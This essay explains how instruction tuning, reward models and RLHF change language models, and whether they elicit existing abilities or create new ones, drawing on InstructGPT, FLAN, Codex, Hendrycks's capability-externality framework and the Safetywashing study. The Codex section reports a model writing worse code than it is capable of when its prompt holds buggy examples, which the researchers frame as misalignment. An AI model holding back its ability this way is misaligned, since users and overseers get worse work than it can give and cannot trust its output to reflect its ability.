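# Eliciting existing AI abilities versus creating new ones: when does safety research advance capabilities?

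## The question and the background it needs

Some research that aims to make AI systems safer also makes them more useful. The standard example is research on methods for getting a language model, a program that produces text, to do what a person asks. Safety researchers developed some of those methods, and companies sell the results. People who work on AI safety have long disagreed about whether this speeds up AI in the sense that matters for risk. Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between elicitation, which brings out an ability a model already has, and capability creation, which gives it a new one.

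OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced a group of models called InstructGPT, includes a small example that illustrates most of the problem. A user asked for an explanation of the moon landing, in a few sentences, for a six-year-old. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained to predict text, responded with more requests to explain things to a six-year-old, including gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT is GPT-3 after further training on examples and ratings from people. The response OpenAI printed from it was one plain sentence about people who went to the moon, took pictures and sent them home.

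*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives more pairs of this kind. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked what a list in some computer code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT wrote the story and explained the list, though not quite correctly. The researchers chose these prompts to make a point but did not select among the outputs, and they noted that GPT-3 does answer the code question roughly half the time. So the untuned model could answer, but it did so unreliably, and a user had to know how to ask.

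Did the tuning advance AI capabilities? A customer paying for access to GPT-3 would probably have said yes, because the tool now returned answers where it had returned exam questions. Someone who wanted to know the most GPT-3 could do with patience and clever prompts might have said no. Fortune (2022) reported the moon-landing behaviour as an "alignment problem", a failure of a system to do what people intend, in what was then OpenAI's only commercial product. The behaviour was both a safety problem and a product defect, and the tuning fixed it.

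### How a language model comes to answer

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

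Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage. The developer runs the model over a huge collection of text and adjusts the weights to reduce the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The sum is small when the model had put high probability on the tokens that really came next. A model that has gone through this stage and no other is a base model. To predict text well it has to pick up a great deal about grammar, facts and how arguments usually run, so a base model can contain a lot of knowledge.

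However, nothing in the formula rewards answering a question. If a web page contains a line telling the reader to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the page may well be a list of writing exercises, and then the best prediction is another exercise. When GPT-3 responded to an instruction this way, it was doing what OpenAI had trained it to do, which was to predict the next word. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that this is very different from safely doing what a user wants.

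Post-training covers all training after pretraining. It changes the weights again, using different data and a different target. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and went through three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This is instruction tuning.
2. They ranked several of the models' outputs for the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores a response by how much people would be expected to like it.
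3. OpenAI then trained the tuned model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a later related method, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

Training a reward model changes only the reward model's own weights. A developer can then use its scores in two ways. One is to train the main model with them, which changes the main model's weights. The other is to have the main model write ten responses and keep the one with the highest score, which gives users better output from the same weights.

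Training InstructGPT took far less computation than pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measured both in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a million billion operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while training the largest model to imitate the demonstrations took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning run took 60. OpenAI argued that because the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, it had little room to teach the model new abilities, so one could think of it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This argument gets weaker as developers devote more computation and data to post-training, and the 2022 ratio may not hold for later models.

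Prompting does not change a model's weights. A prompt is the text that a model receives when someone uses it, and different prompts produce different continuations from the same model. To get a good answer from a base model, the user writes the opening of a document that is likely to continue with one. The opening might be a transcript in which a person asks a helpful expert the question, or a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. Ouyang and colleagues remarked that GPT-3 could do the French and programming tasks but needed more careful prompting.

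Not every base model built since behaves like the one in the moon-landing example. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question, however badly, or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the researchers put the question in a template, a fixed piece of text that presents it as a turn in a conversation between a user and an assistant. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Qwen2.5 models did best without one, answering every time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's developer had included questions joined to answers in the pretraining text. This is plausible, and if it is right, some of what OpenAI did in post-training in 2022 had moved into pretraining. Knowing that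 a model is a base model therefore tells us little about what sort of text it was trained on.

A scaffold, also called a harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. *ZeroSearch* (2025) contains a simple one. The prompt instructs the model to reason first and, if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, to write a search query between two agreed markers. Ordinary software carries out the search and returns the results as text between another pair of markers, and the model continues from there. It can search as many times as it needs to before writing its final answer. Throughout, the model itself only produces tokens. The loop alone does not change the model's weights, but *ZeroSearch* also trains the model to use the loop well, and that training does change them.

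Pretraining and post-training change a model's weights, while prompting and scaffolds do not. There is no reason to assume that this distinction matches the one between new and existing abilities. For example, a few hours of tuning can change the weights just enough to make a model answer in full sentences. A search tool changes no weights but gives the whole system access to facts that appeared after pretraining ended. There are several rival answers to what should count as a capability and whether it belongs to the model or to the system around it.

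### Capability externality

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. AI safety research has a capability externality when it speeds up progress in AI capabilities as a side effect.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explain the idea with three imaginary models. A researcher starts from model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Model B has a better safety score and the same general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. Model C also has a better safety score, but its general capabilities are greater too. This extra capability is the externality. It makes C's overall effect on safety harder to judge, because a more capable model may avoid more mistakes but also do more damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that capabilities are not bad in themselves.

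One of their examples is the kind of training that produced InstructGPT. They argue that reinforcement learning on users' preferences over tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code can amount to making a model more intelligent in general, since users prefer smarter models. They treat truthfulness similarly. A model can become more truthful by being more honest, by having better-calibrated confidence, or by being right more often, and the last of these is a general capability.

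Safety researchers worry about advancing capabilities because faster progress leaves less time for safety work. Many of them expect that AI systems will at some point be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that methods for controlling such systems will take years to work out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety work needs fifteen years and the dangerous systems are twenty years away. A project that shortens the safety work by one year but brings the dangerous systems six years closer eliminates the five-year margin, even though it sped up the safety work.

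Hendrycks and Mazeika's three models differ in their scores, whereas the worry about time concerns the pace of a whole field, and either can change without much change in the other. A better score barely affects the pace if other people would have reached it within months anyway. The field might also speed up because of a model that is no more capable than the last one but much easier to use.

### Two answers

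Some researchers hold that only raw competence matters for risk, meaning the best performance anyone can draw from a model within a stated budget of attempts, prompting and light training. In their view, a model is dangerous because of what it can do at its best, such as breaking into a secure computer network or carrying out a long plan without help. A clumsy interface would not hold back a determined attacker for long, and it would not hold back a system pursuing its own aims at all. Training GPT-3 to answer a question about the moon made it a better product but left its best performance about the same, so the training hardly moved the date at which AI becomes dangerous.

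Others reply that usability matters, meaning how easily and reliably an ordinary user gets that performance. They argue that a model that answers questions attracts users, who bring revenue, and that revenue attracts investors and competitors. The new money pays for larger training runs, which do raise raw competence. Their usual example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. They can grant that tuning taught GPT-3 nothing and still conclude that it brought dangerous systems closer. The dispute is then about how large the indirect effect is and how much of it would have happened anyway.

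Much practical work depends on which answer is right. Applied alignment work, which tries to make present-day models behave as people intend, often looks like InstructGPT: someone finds a way in which a model fails its users and trains the failure away. Ouyang and colleagues defended this approach as alignment research because working on real systems quickly shows which methods succeed. They also concluded that, at least for the tasks their customers brought, spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones. If only raw competence matters, that conclusion is good news for safety with a small side effect. It also gives companies a reason to invest if usability drives the race. Researchers choosing projects and funders with safety budgets therefore have to decide whether such work counts as safety progress, acceleration, or both.

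Safety researchers have had little guidance on this question. *Project Proposal: Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, posted to an online forum, said that nobody, as far as its author knew, had tried to evaluate the question thoroughly and systematically. The author suspected that prevailing attitudes might partly reflect motivated reasoning, because researchers want to continue their existing work, and partly the comfort of seeing that nobody else is worried. The proposal was for one to four people to study the question, for up to two years if it proved tractable, and write practical guidelines on when a safety researcher should be concerned about advancing capabilities.

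## What counts as a capability

The question of whether instruction tuning made GPT-3 more capable could be about raw competence, default performance, or value. Raw competence is the model's best performance within a stated budget. Default performance is what an ordinary user gets from an ordinary request on the first try. Value is how much better off users are for having the model. People use "capability" for all three, sometimes within one argument, and a technique can change one a great deal while barely changing another.

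An invented example shows how far the verdicts can diverge. A company has a language model and 1,000 bookkeeping tasks with known answers. When a bookkeeper types in each task in her own words and takes the first response, the model gets 200 right. Engineers then write a careful prompt, let the same model try each task up to 50 times, and count a task as done if any attempt is correct. With this method, the model completes 700. Next, the company fine-tunes the model on a few thousand good responses and repeats both tests. The model now completes 600 tasks with the bookkeeper's requests and 710 with the engineers' method.

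To work out the value, suppose a task takes 20 minutes by hand, while asking the model and checking its response takes 5. If the response is wrong, the bookkeeper does the task by hand after all. With the untuned model, which fails on 80% of tasks, she spends an average of

$$5 + 0.8 \times 20 = 21 \text{ minutes}$$

per task. This is longer than working without the model, so she has no reason to use it. With the tuned model she spends $5 + 0.4 \times 20 = 13$ minutes and saves 7.

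| Meaning of "capability" | What the company measures | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw competence | Tasks completed within 50 attempts | 700 | 710 |
| Default performance | Tasks completed on the first ordinary request | 200 | 600 |
| Value | Minutes saved per task | None | 7 |

The tuning added almost nothing to the model's capability if capability means raw competence, and a difference of ten tasks could even be chance. It tripled capability if the word means default performance, and it turned a useless product into a useful one if the measure is value.

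The raw competence figures also depend on the budget. With 5 attempts per task, the model might complete 450 tasks before tuning and 680 after, which would make the same tuning look like a large gain. The right budget depends on who is using the model. Fifty attempts are practical if a program can check each one automatically, but they don't help someone who cannot recognise a correct answer. A claim about what a model "can" do is therefore incomplete without a budget. This is also why researchers speak of accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget.

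Value depends on things outside the model. If a better display cut the checking time from 5 minutes to 3, the bookkeeper would spend 19 minutes per task with the untuned model. That would make the model just worth using, without any change to its weights.

### General capabilities and commercial value

Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, wants to count general, measurable abilities as capabilities. In a questionnaire for safety researchers, he and Mazeika ask whether a piece of work advances any of nineteen "general goals" or anything similar. The goals include prediction, reasoning, planning, efficiency and data compression. They also include "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness", so by this list InstructGPT advanced capabilities almost by definition. Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask whether capabilities researchers already work on the task, and whether general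 cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do at it. They caution that no single answer is decisive.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to measure the side effects of their methods, such as changes in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They use the example of anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike those a model normally sees. Image models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to be better at this, so a researcher can improve anomaly detection just by building a more accurate model. Some methods improve it by more than expected from the gain in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to look for those.

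The list of general goals mixes different meanings of capability. Reasoning and planning concern what a model can do at its best. Helpfulness depends largely on default performance, because users judge the response they get. Internet access, also on the list, comes from the scaffold around the model. In the bookkeeping example, the tuned model is far more helpful with almost the same raw competence, and under the list this counts as a capability gain. A cautious researcher may want to count it, but then a technique can qualify as capabilities research without enabling any model to do anything new.

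Hendrycks does not count commercial value as a capability. The questionnaire mentions "economic utility" separately from general capabilities. He defended the separation in an exchange with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did early work on learning from human feedback, in the comments on the forum post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. Hendrycks had claimed that many kinds of safety research have no capability externality, including most work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes), work on transparency, and efforts so far to make models honest.

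Christiano disagreed, arguing that unreliability keeps companies from using machine learning in many applications, so any method that makes practical systems more robust also makes products more valuable. He disagreed even more strongly about honesty, because models that confidently state falsehoods were a major obstacle to deployment at companies such as Google. He also complained that people seemed to use "capabilities" to mean just "anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term", which he considered a very fuzzy definition.

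If Hendrycks uses capability to mean value, nearly all useful safety work advances capabilities, including the work he recommends, and the label no longer helps anyone choose between projects. If he means something narrower, he has to specify what.

In his reply, he chose the narrower meaning. He said he did not equate general capabilities with making something more valuable, and he repeated most of the list as examples of very general abilities that improve intelligence. He accepted that safety is commercially valuable. Companies are more likely to deploy a system they regard as safe, so even pure safety work could bring dangerous systems a little closer. He considered this effect very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities. He also objected that the same worry would count against any discussion of catastrophic risk from AI, since that too could attract attention and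 investment to the field.

Hendrycks would trust measurements over intuitions when deciding whether a field counts as safety or capabilities research. Work on adversarial robustness currently lowers ImageNet accuracy. If it became the best way to raise that accuracy, he wrote, many capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should work on something else. He applied the same standard to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, and could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of it. Christiano, however, thought that interpretability often had substantial side effects on capabilities.

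Hendrycks's definition is workable, but he did not keep to it in the exchange. His main example of harm was that OpenAI's work on InstructGPT had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier than otherwise, which made Google more competitive and brought many billions of dollars into AI. That harm comes from the product's value to the people who wanted it. If instruction tuning can cause harm this way, a method that stops models from making things up could too. Hendrycks could answer that the effect is much larger for instruction tuning, and he may be right, but a definition of capability cannot settle the size of an economic effect. Separately, the two also disagreed about how to trade safety gains against acceleration.

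### Misalignment as unused ability

Some months before it announced InstructGPT, OpenAI had drawn the line in a different place. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, described Codex, a language model for writing computer programs. They wanted to find problems that would not improve, or might get worse, as models became more capable. An informal definition in use at the time was that a model is aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants. However, it is unclear whether a language model has intentions, so Chen and colleagues proposed conditions that an experiment could check. Suppose that a model outputs B when the user would prefer A. They call the model misaligned if it is

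1. capable of outputting A instead, and
2. capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" uses "capable" broadly. A model is capable of a task if someone can get it to perform the task through prompting, fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, direct changes to its internals, or any other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". It is also capable of a task if it can do another task that requires the first one.

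The researchers tested Codex with prompts that contained subtly buggy code. It wrote worse code after these prompts than after prompts with high-quality code, which showed that it was capable of better. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap was wider for larger models. For the second condition, the researchers relied partly on the assumption that someone could easily fine-tune the model to detect such an instruction. As an alternative explanation, they noted that buggy prompts might disrupt the model's performance because they are so unlike its training data. But Codex also wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained no examples, which is harder to explain that way.

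Under this definition, fixing misalignment is always elicitation, because a model counts as misaligned only if it already has the ability. GPT-3, for example, could already answer the question about computer code, though unreliably, so tuning that made it reliable did not create the ability. The definition and Hendrycks's list therefore classify the same change in opposite ways, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

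This mostly restates the question of whether instruction tuning adds capabilities. To tell whether a tuning run fixed misalignment or added an ability, we need to know whether the untuned model was capable of the behaviour. Success after light fine-tuning is supposed to prove that it was, but only if the fine-tuning drew on an ability the model already had, which is what we were trying to find out.

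The condition about data offers a partial way out of this circle, since anyone can compare the size of a tuning set with the size of a pretraining set. OpenAI's later argument that InstructGPT's training was too small to teach much relies on a similar comparison. But the quantity of data is weak evidence of what training added, because a small amount can carry new information. If a model trains on a forty-page manual for a newly invented programming language and then writes programs in that language, it has learned to do something it could not do before, even though the manual is tiny compared with any pretraining set. A developer might also use an enormous amount of computation only to make a model reliable at something it already managed one time in ten.

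Success through prompting alone seems like better evidence of a latent capability, because the weights stay the same, but the content of the prompt still matters. If someone pasted the whole manual for a programming language into the prompt, the model might write working programs in that language even if it appeared nowhere in the training data. It makes sense to say that the model had a latent ability to learn from manuals, but it would be odd to say that it had a latent ability to write that language.

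The definition is useful because it requires people to discuss specific behaviours. "Is this model capable?" is too vague to answer, but "does the untuned model write correct code when the examples in its prompt are correct?" can be tested. The widening gap between best and default performance in larger Codex models is also a reason for caution about elicitation. If larger models fall further short of their best, a technique that closes the gap will add more to default performance with each new generation, even if it never adds to raw competence.

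### A capability score built from benchmarks

Hendrycks later helped turn his preference for measurement into a general method in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The paper builds a single score for general capability and checks how closely results on well-known safety tests follow it. It uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They started with 12 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. These covered subjects such as school mathematics, medical knowledge and everyday reasoning. For each benchmark they rescaled the results so that the average across models was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most from model to model. The score of model $i$ is

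$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j^2 = 1$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the model's rescaled result on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight. If all the weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on everything would score about 3.5. The actual scores for chat models, those with post-training for conversation or instructions, ran from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model.

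This one number accounts for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks therefore tend to do well on the others, which supports Hendrycks's view that we can measure general capability. Models with higher scores also did much better on tests of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation with the capability score, which is 100% if the benchmark and the score put the models in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. They treat anything below 40% as low. For MT-Bench, which uses language models to judge how well a chatbot handles 80 conversations, the correlation was 78.7%. For IFEval, which tests instructions that software can check, such as a minimum word count, it was 57.8%. For another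 test, in which users try to trick the model into breaking its rules, it was 16.1%.

These figures partly support Hendrycks's list. Helpfulness, if MT-Bench is a fair measure of it, correlates closely with general capability. "Executing clear instructions" is harder to classify. A correlation of 57.8% is moderate, but MATH, a mathematics benchmark and one of the 12 that make up the score, has a correlation of only 61.5%. Sticking to instructions when a user tries to undermine them looks like a separate property.

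Ren and colleagues go further and dismiss many of the distinctions people make between capability and alignment with human preferences, including the one between what a model can do and how easily people can direct it. The correlations are not enough to justify dismissing this distinction. A company that can afford a huge pretraining run can usually afford careful post-training too, so capable models might follow instructions well even if the two properties were unrelated. This can't fully explain the results, because MT-Bench also had a correlation of 64.2% among base models, which have had no post-training. Raw competence clearly contributes to what people like in a response, but a technique could still make a particular model easier to direct without making it more capable.

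*Safetywashing* illustrates the difference between comparing models and changing one. The Brier score measures the error in a model's stated probabilities. Across chat models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so a company that uses it to compare a new model with an old one is mostly comparing their accuracy. But Ren and colleagues accept that when researchers compare techniques on a single model, the score may isolate how well the model judges its own uncertainty. Similarly, MT-Bench scores could track capability across models and still rise for other reasons when a company tunes one of them. Ren and colleagues reply that rules such as "hold the model constant" tend to break down once a benchmark becomes popular. This is a fair criticism of how companies report progress, but it does not show what a given technique did to a given model.

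The capability score, as built, also cannot separate elicited gains from new ones. Base models and chat models were scored in separate runs, so a score shows only where a model stands within its own group. Llama-2 70B scored 2.10 as a base model and 1.21 as a chat model, while Llama-3 70B scored 4.47 and 4.58. Because 0 represents a different average in each group, these scores don't show whether post-training harmed or helped either model.

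Even with all the models on one scale, a benchmark score would be closer to default performance than to raw competence, because each benchmark has a fixed procedure. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, a model gets credit only when its answer exactly matches the correct one. Its score would rise whether it learned to do the sums or only learned to present its answer in the expected form.

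A better test would score the same model before and after tuning, once with a single attempt per task and once with many attempts and carefully chosen prompts. Pure elicitation should raise the single-attempt score and leave the many-attempt score roughly unchanged, as in the bookkeeping example with 50 attempts, while a new ability should raise both. Even then, the conclusion would hold only for the number of attempts the researchers chose. With 5 attempts per task, the bookkeeping model solves 230 more tasks after the same tuning and appears to have learned a great deal.

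## How instruction tuning and reward models change behaviour

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Instruction tuning and RLHF shift probability from some responses to others. Whether this adds abilities depends largely on how improbable a good response was beforehand, and on whether the training data contained that response or training only rewarded the model for producing it.

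### Demonstrations

In the first stage, the developer trains the model on prompts $x$ paired with good responses $y$, adjusting the weights to reduce

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the examples. This is the pretraining loss again, applied to responses that people wrote for the purpose. The log probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so a token that the model had given a 90% chance adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it had given a 1% chance adds 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the model did not expect.

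After the request about the moon landing, GPT-3 gave a high probability to another exercise and a low probability to the opening words of a real explanation. Training raises the probability of such openings. A model that already has the facts can predict much of what follows. If it lacks them, the words that state them also have a low probability, and training raises it in the same way. The loss function does not distinguish learning how to respond from learning new facts.

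In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) object to treating supervised tuning as mere imitation. Its effect depends on the source of the demonstrations. Demonstrations of something the model already does fairly well only make the model more reliable at it. Demonstrations from a stronger model, or from a long search for solutions, can teach it behaviour it would never have produced alone. If the demonstrations contain no example of a behaviour, the supervised loss gives the model no way to discover it.

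InstructGPT's demonstrations may have mostly taught the model a manner of responding. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes over demonstrations written by contractors. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting the exact words of demonstrations it had not seen, yet further passes still improved both its reward-model scores and people's ratings. This is only a hint, since a model could also pick up useful facts while overfitting.

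### Comparisons and the reward model

For the second stage, contractors saw between four and nine responses to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number $r$. For each pair, with $y_w$ the response that the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the loss is

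$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training reduces its average over all pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers the first response. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

The InstructGPT reward model predicted the choices of the contractors who trained it 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward model did nearly as well as another contractor would have. It had only 6 billion weights, while the largest model it helped train had 175 billion. A reward model that small probably didn't supply facts that the larger model lacked, but it could still predict which of several responses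 people would like.

Human preferences are an imperfect guide to quality. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT responded that too many factors were involved for anyone to predict the result accurately. (GPT-3 responded that a pumpkin is a strong magnet.) Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused such hedging by telling contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

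### Reinforcement learning and β

In the third stage, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Since the reward model is imperfect, pushing without limit would favour responses that exploit its mistakes. The developer therefore charges a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, training looks for the distribution $q$ over responses that maximises

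$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $p_0$ is the starting distribution. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Many accounts take $p_0$ to be the base model. For InstructGPT it was the model that had already learned from demonstrations.

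To find the best $q$, set the derivative with respect to each $q(y \mid x)$ to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. This gives

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that enforces the sum. Both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every response, so the solution is

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

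and $Z(x)$ just rescales everything to sum to 1. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{R/\beta}$.

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes changes to the model's original behaviour. When $\beta$ is large, even a big difference in reward barely changes the model, and when it is small, nearly all the probability goes to the responses with the highest reward.

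Suppose a model answers a question correctly 2% of the time, counting every way of wording the correct answer. Correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The odds of a correct answer start at 0.02 to 0.98, or about 0.0204. Training multiplies them by $e^{1/0.2} = e^5$, which is about 148. The new odds are about 3.03, so the model answers correctly about 75% of the time. The table shows the results for other values of $\beta$, and for a correct answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion.

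| β | Factor on the odds | New probability, starting from 2% | New probability, starting from one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% | 1 in 368 million |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13% | 1 in 135 million |
| 0.2 | 148 | 75% | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.8% | 1 in 45,000 |

A user who asks once would see the first model go from nearly useless to good. Someone who asked the untuned model 69 times would have had the same 75% chance of getting at least one correct answer as someone who asked the tuned model once. Tuning saved that person 68 attempts and the work of picking out the correct answer.

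The same training with $\beta = 0.2$ has no noticeable effect on the answer that starts at one in a billion. A small enough $\beta$ would in theory make that answer likely, but reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model writes during training, and a run that sampled a million responses to this question would have about a one in a thousand chance of producing the correct answer even once. The same arithmetic applies to RLVR, where an automatic check supplies the reward. A demonstration avoids this problem because it gives the model an answer that someone else has already found.

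In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) go further and argue from the formula that RLHF cannot extend a base model's abilities at all. They define a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero. Multiplying zero by $e^{R/\beta}$ still gives zero, so RLHF never adds a capacity.

The algebra is right, but the definition makes the conclusion nearly trivial. As Li and Liu point out, a language model gives a vast number of token sequences a nonzero probability. By that standard, almost any model already has the ability to do almost any task, even if it would need a billion attempts. Li and Liu instead use accessible support, which depends on a budget. The answer at 2% is within the accessible support of anyone who can make a few hundred attempts, but nobody has the budget to reach the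 answer at one in a billion.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and very little of it concerned code. The tuned model still answered questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though it often responded in English. Training on some prompts evidently changed its behaviour on very different ones, and the formula cannot predict how far such changes spread.

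### The gains from FLAN and InstructGPT

Before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, Google researchers tested how far instruction tuning carries over to new tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets for language tasks and wrote ten templates for each that put its task into words, such as a request to translate a given sentence into French. They then tuned a base model with 137 billion weights on the datasets in this form and called the result FLAN.

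To test FLAN on unfamiliar tasks, its developers sorted the datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and reading comprehension. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate version of the model on the other clusters. With the best template for each task, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given solved examples. On 10 datasets, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with them. FLAN and GPT-3 came from different pretraining runs, so comparing FLAN with its own base model better isolates the effect of instruction tuning. FLAN outperformed its base model on most datasets too.

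FLAN did much better than its base model on tasks that people naturally phrase as instructions, such as answering questions, but it beat the base model on only three of seven tasks that just required finishing a sentence or paragraph. A base model already continues unfinished text, so it did not need tuning to do what these tasks required. When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from the training data but kept the tasks, the model did substantially worse on new tasks, so practice on the tasks alone does not explain the gains.

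This looks like elicitation, and the small amount of tuning supports that interpretation. FLAN's tuning processed about 250 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining dataset. But two results make the interpretation less certain. Performance on new tasks kept rising as Wei and colleagues added training clusters, with no sign of levelling off, so the model may have learned something from the tasks that carried over. The same tuning also made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks might have used up the smaller models' capacity.

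Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT by having contractors compare models' responses to prompts from OpenAI customers who had contributed no training data. The contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The tuning took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining.

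Tuning the small model improved what customers got on the first try more than a hundredfold increase in size would have. But with 1.3 billion weights, the tuned model almost certainly knew less than GPT-3 and could solve fewer hard problems. More than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where doing what the customer wanted matters a lot and specialised knowledge often does not. The contractors might well have chosen differently if the prompts had been difficult exam questions.

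To give GPT-3 a fair chance, two of the researchers also spent an hour each looking for opening text that would get it to follow instructions, and they used the reward model's scores to choose the best one. With that text in front of every prompt, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%. If 50% would be a tie, an hour's work by each of two people closed 14 of the 35 points separating the models, and nobody knows how much a month of such work would have closed.

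InstructGPT also won 78% of comparisons with a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had tuned on FLAN's data. That version had trained on about a million examples, versus 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for InstructGPT, but it did only about as well as GPT-3 with the winning opening text. Customers' requests looked different from academic datasets, so for usability, the match between the training examples and what people would ask mattered more than the number of examples.

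### GPT-4's exams before and after RLHF

A better test of raw competence would compare the base and tuned models on questions that have right answers, using a prompt that makes the task clear to the base model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) comes close. It gives scores for the base model and the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including school subjects, medicine, law school admission and wine. The prompt began with solved questions and sample explanations. GPT-4 then wrote its own explanation for a new question and chose a letter. A base model can continue such a document without training in following instructions.

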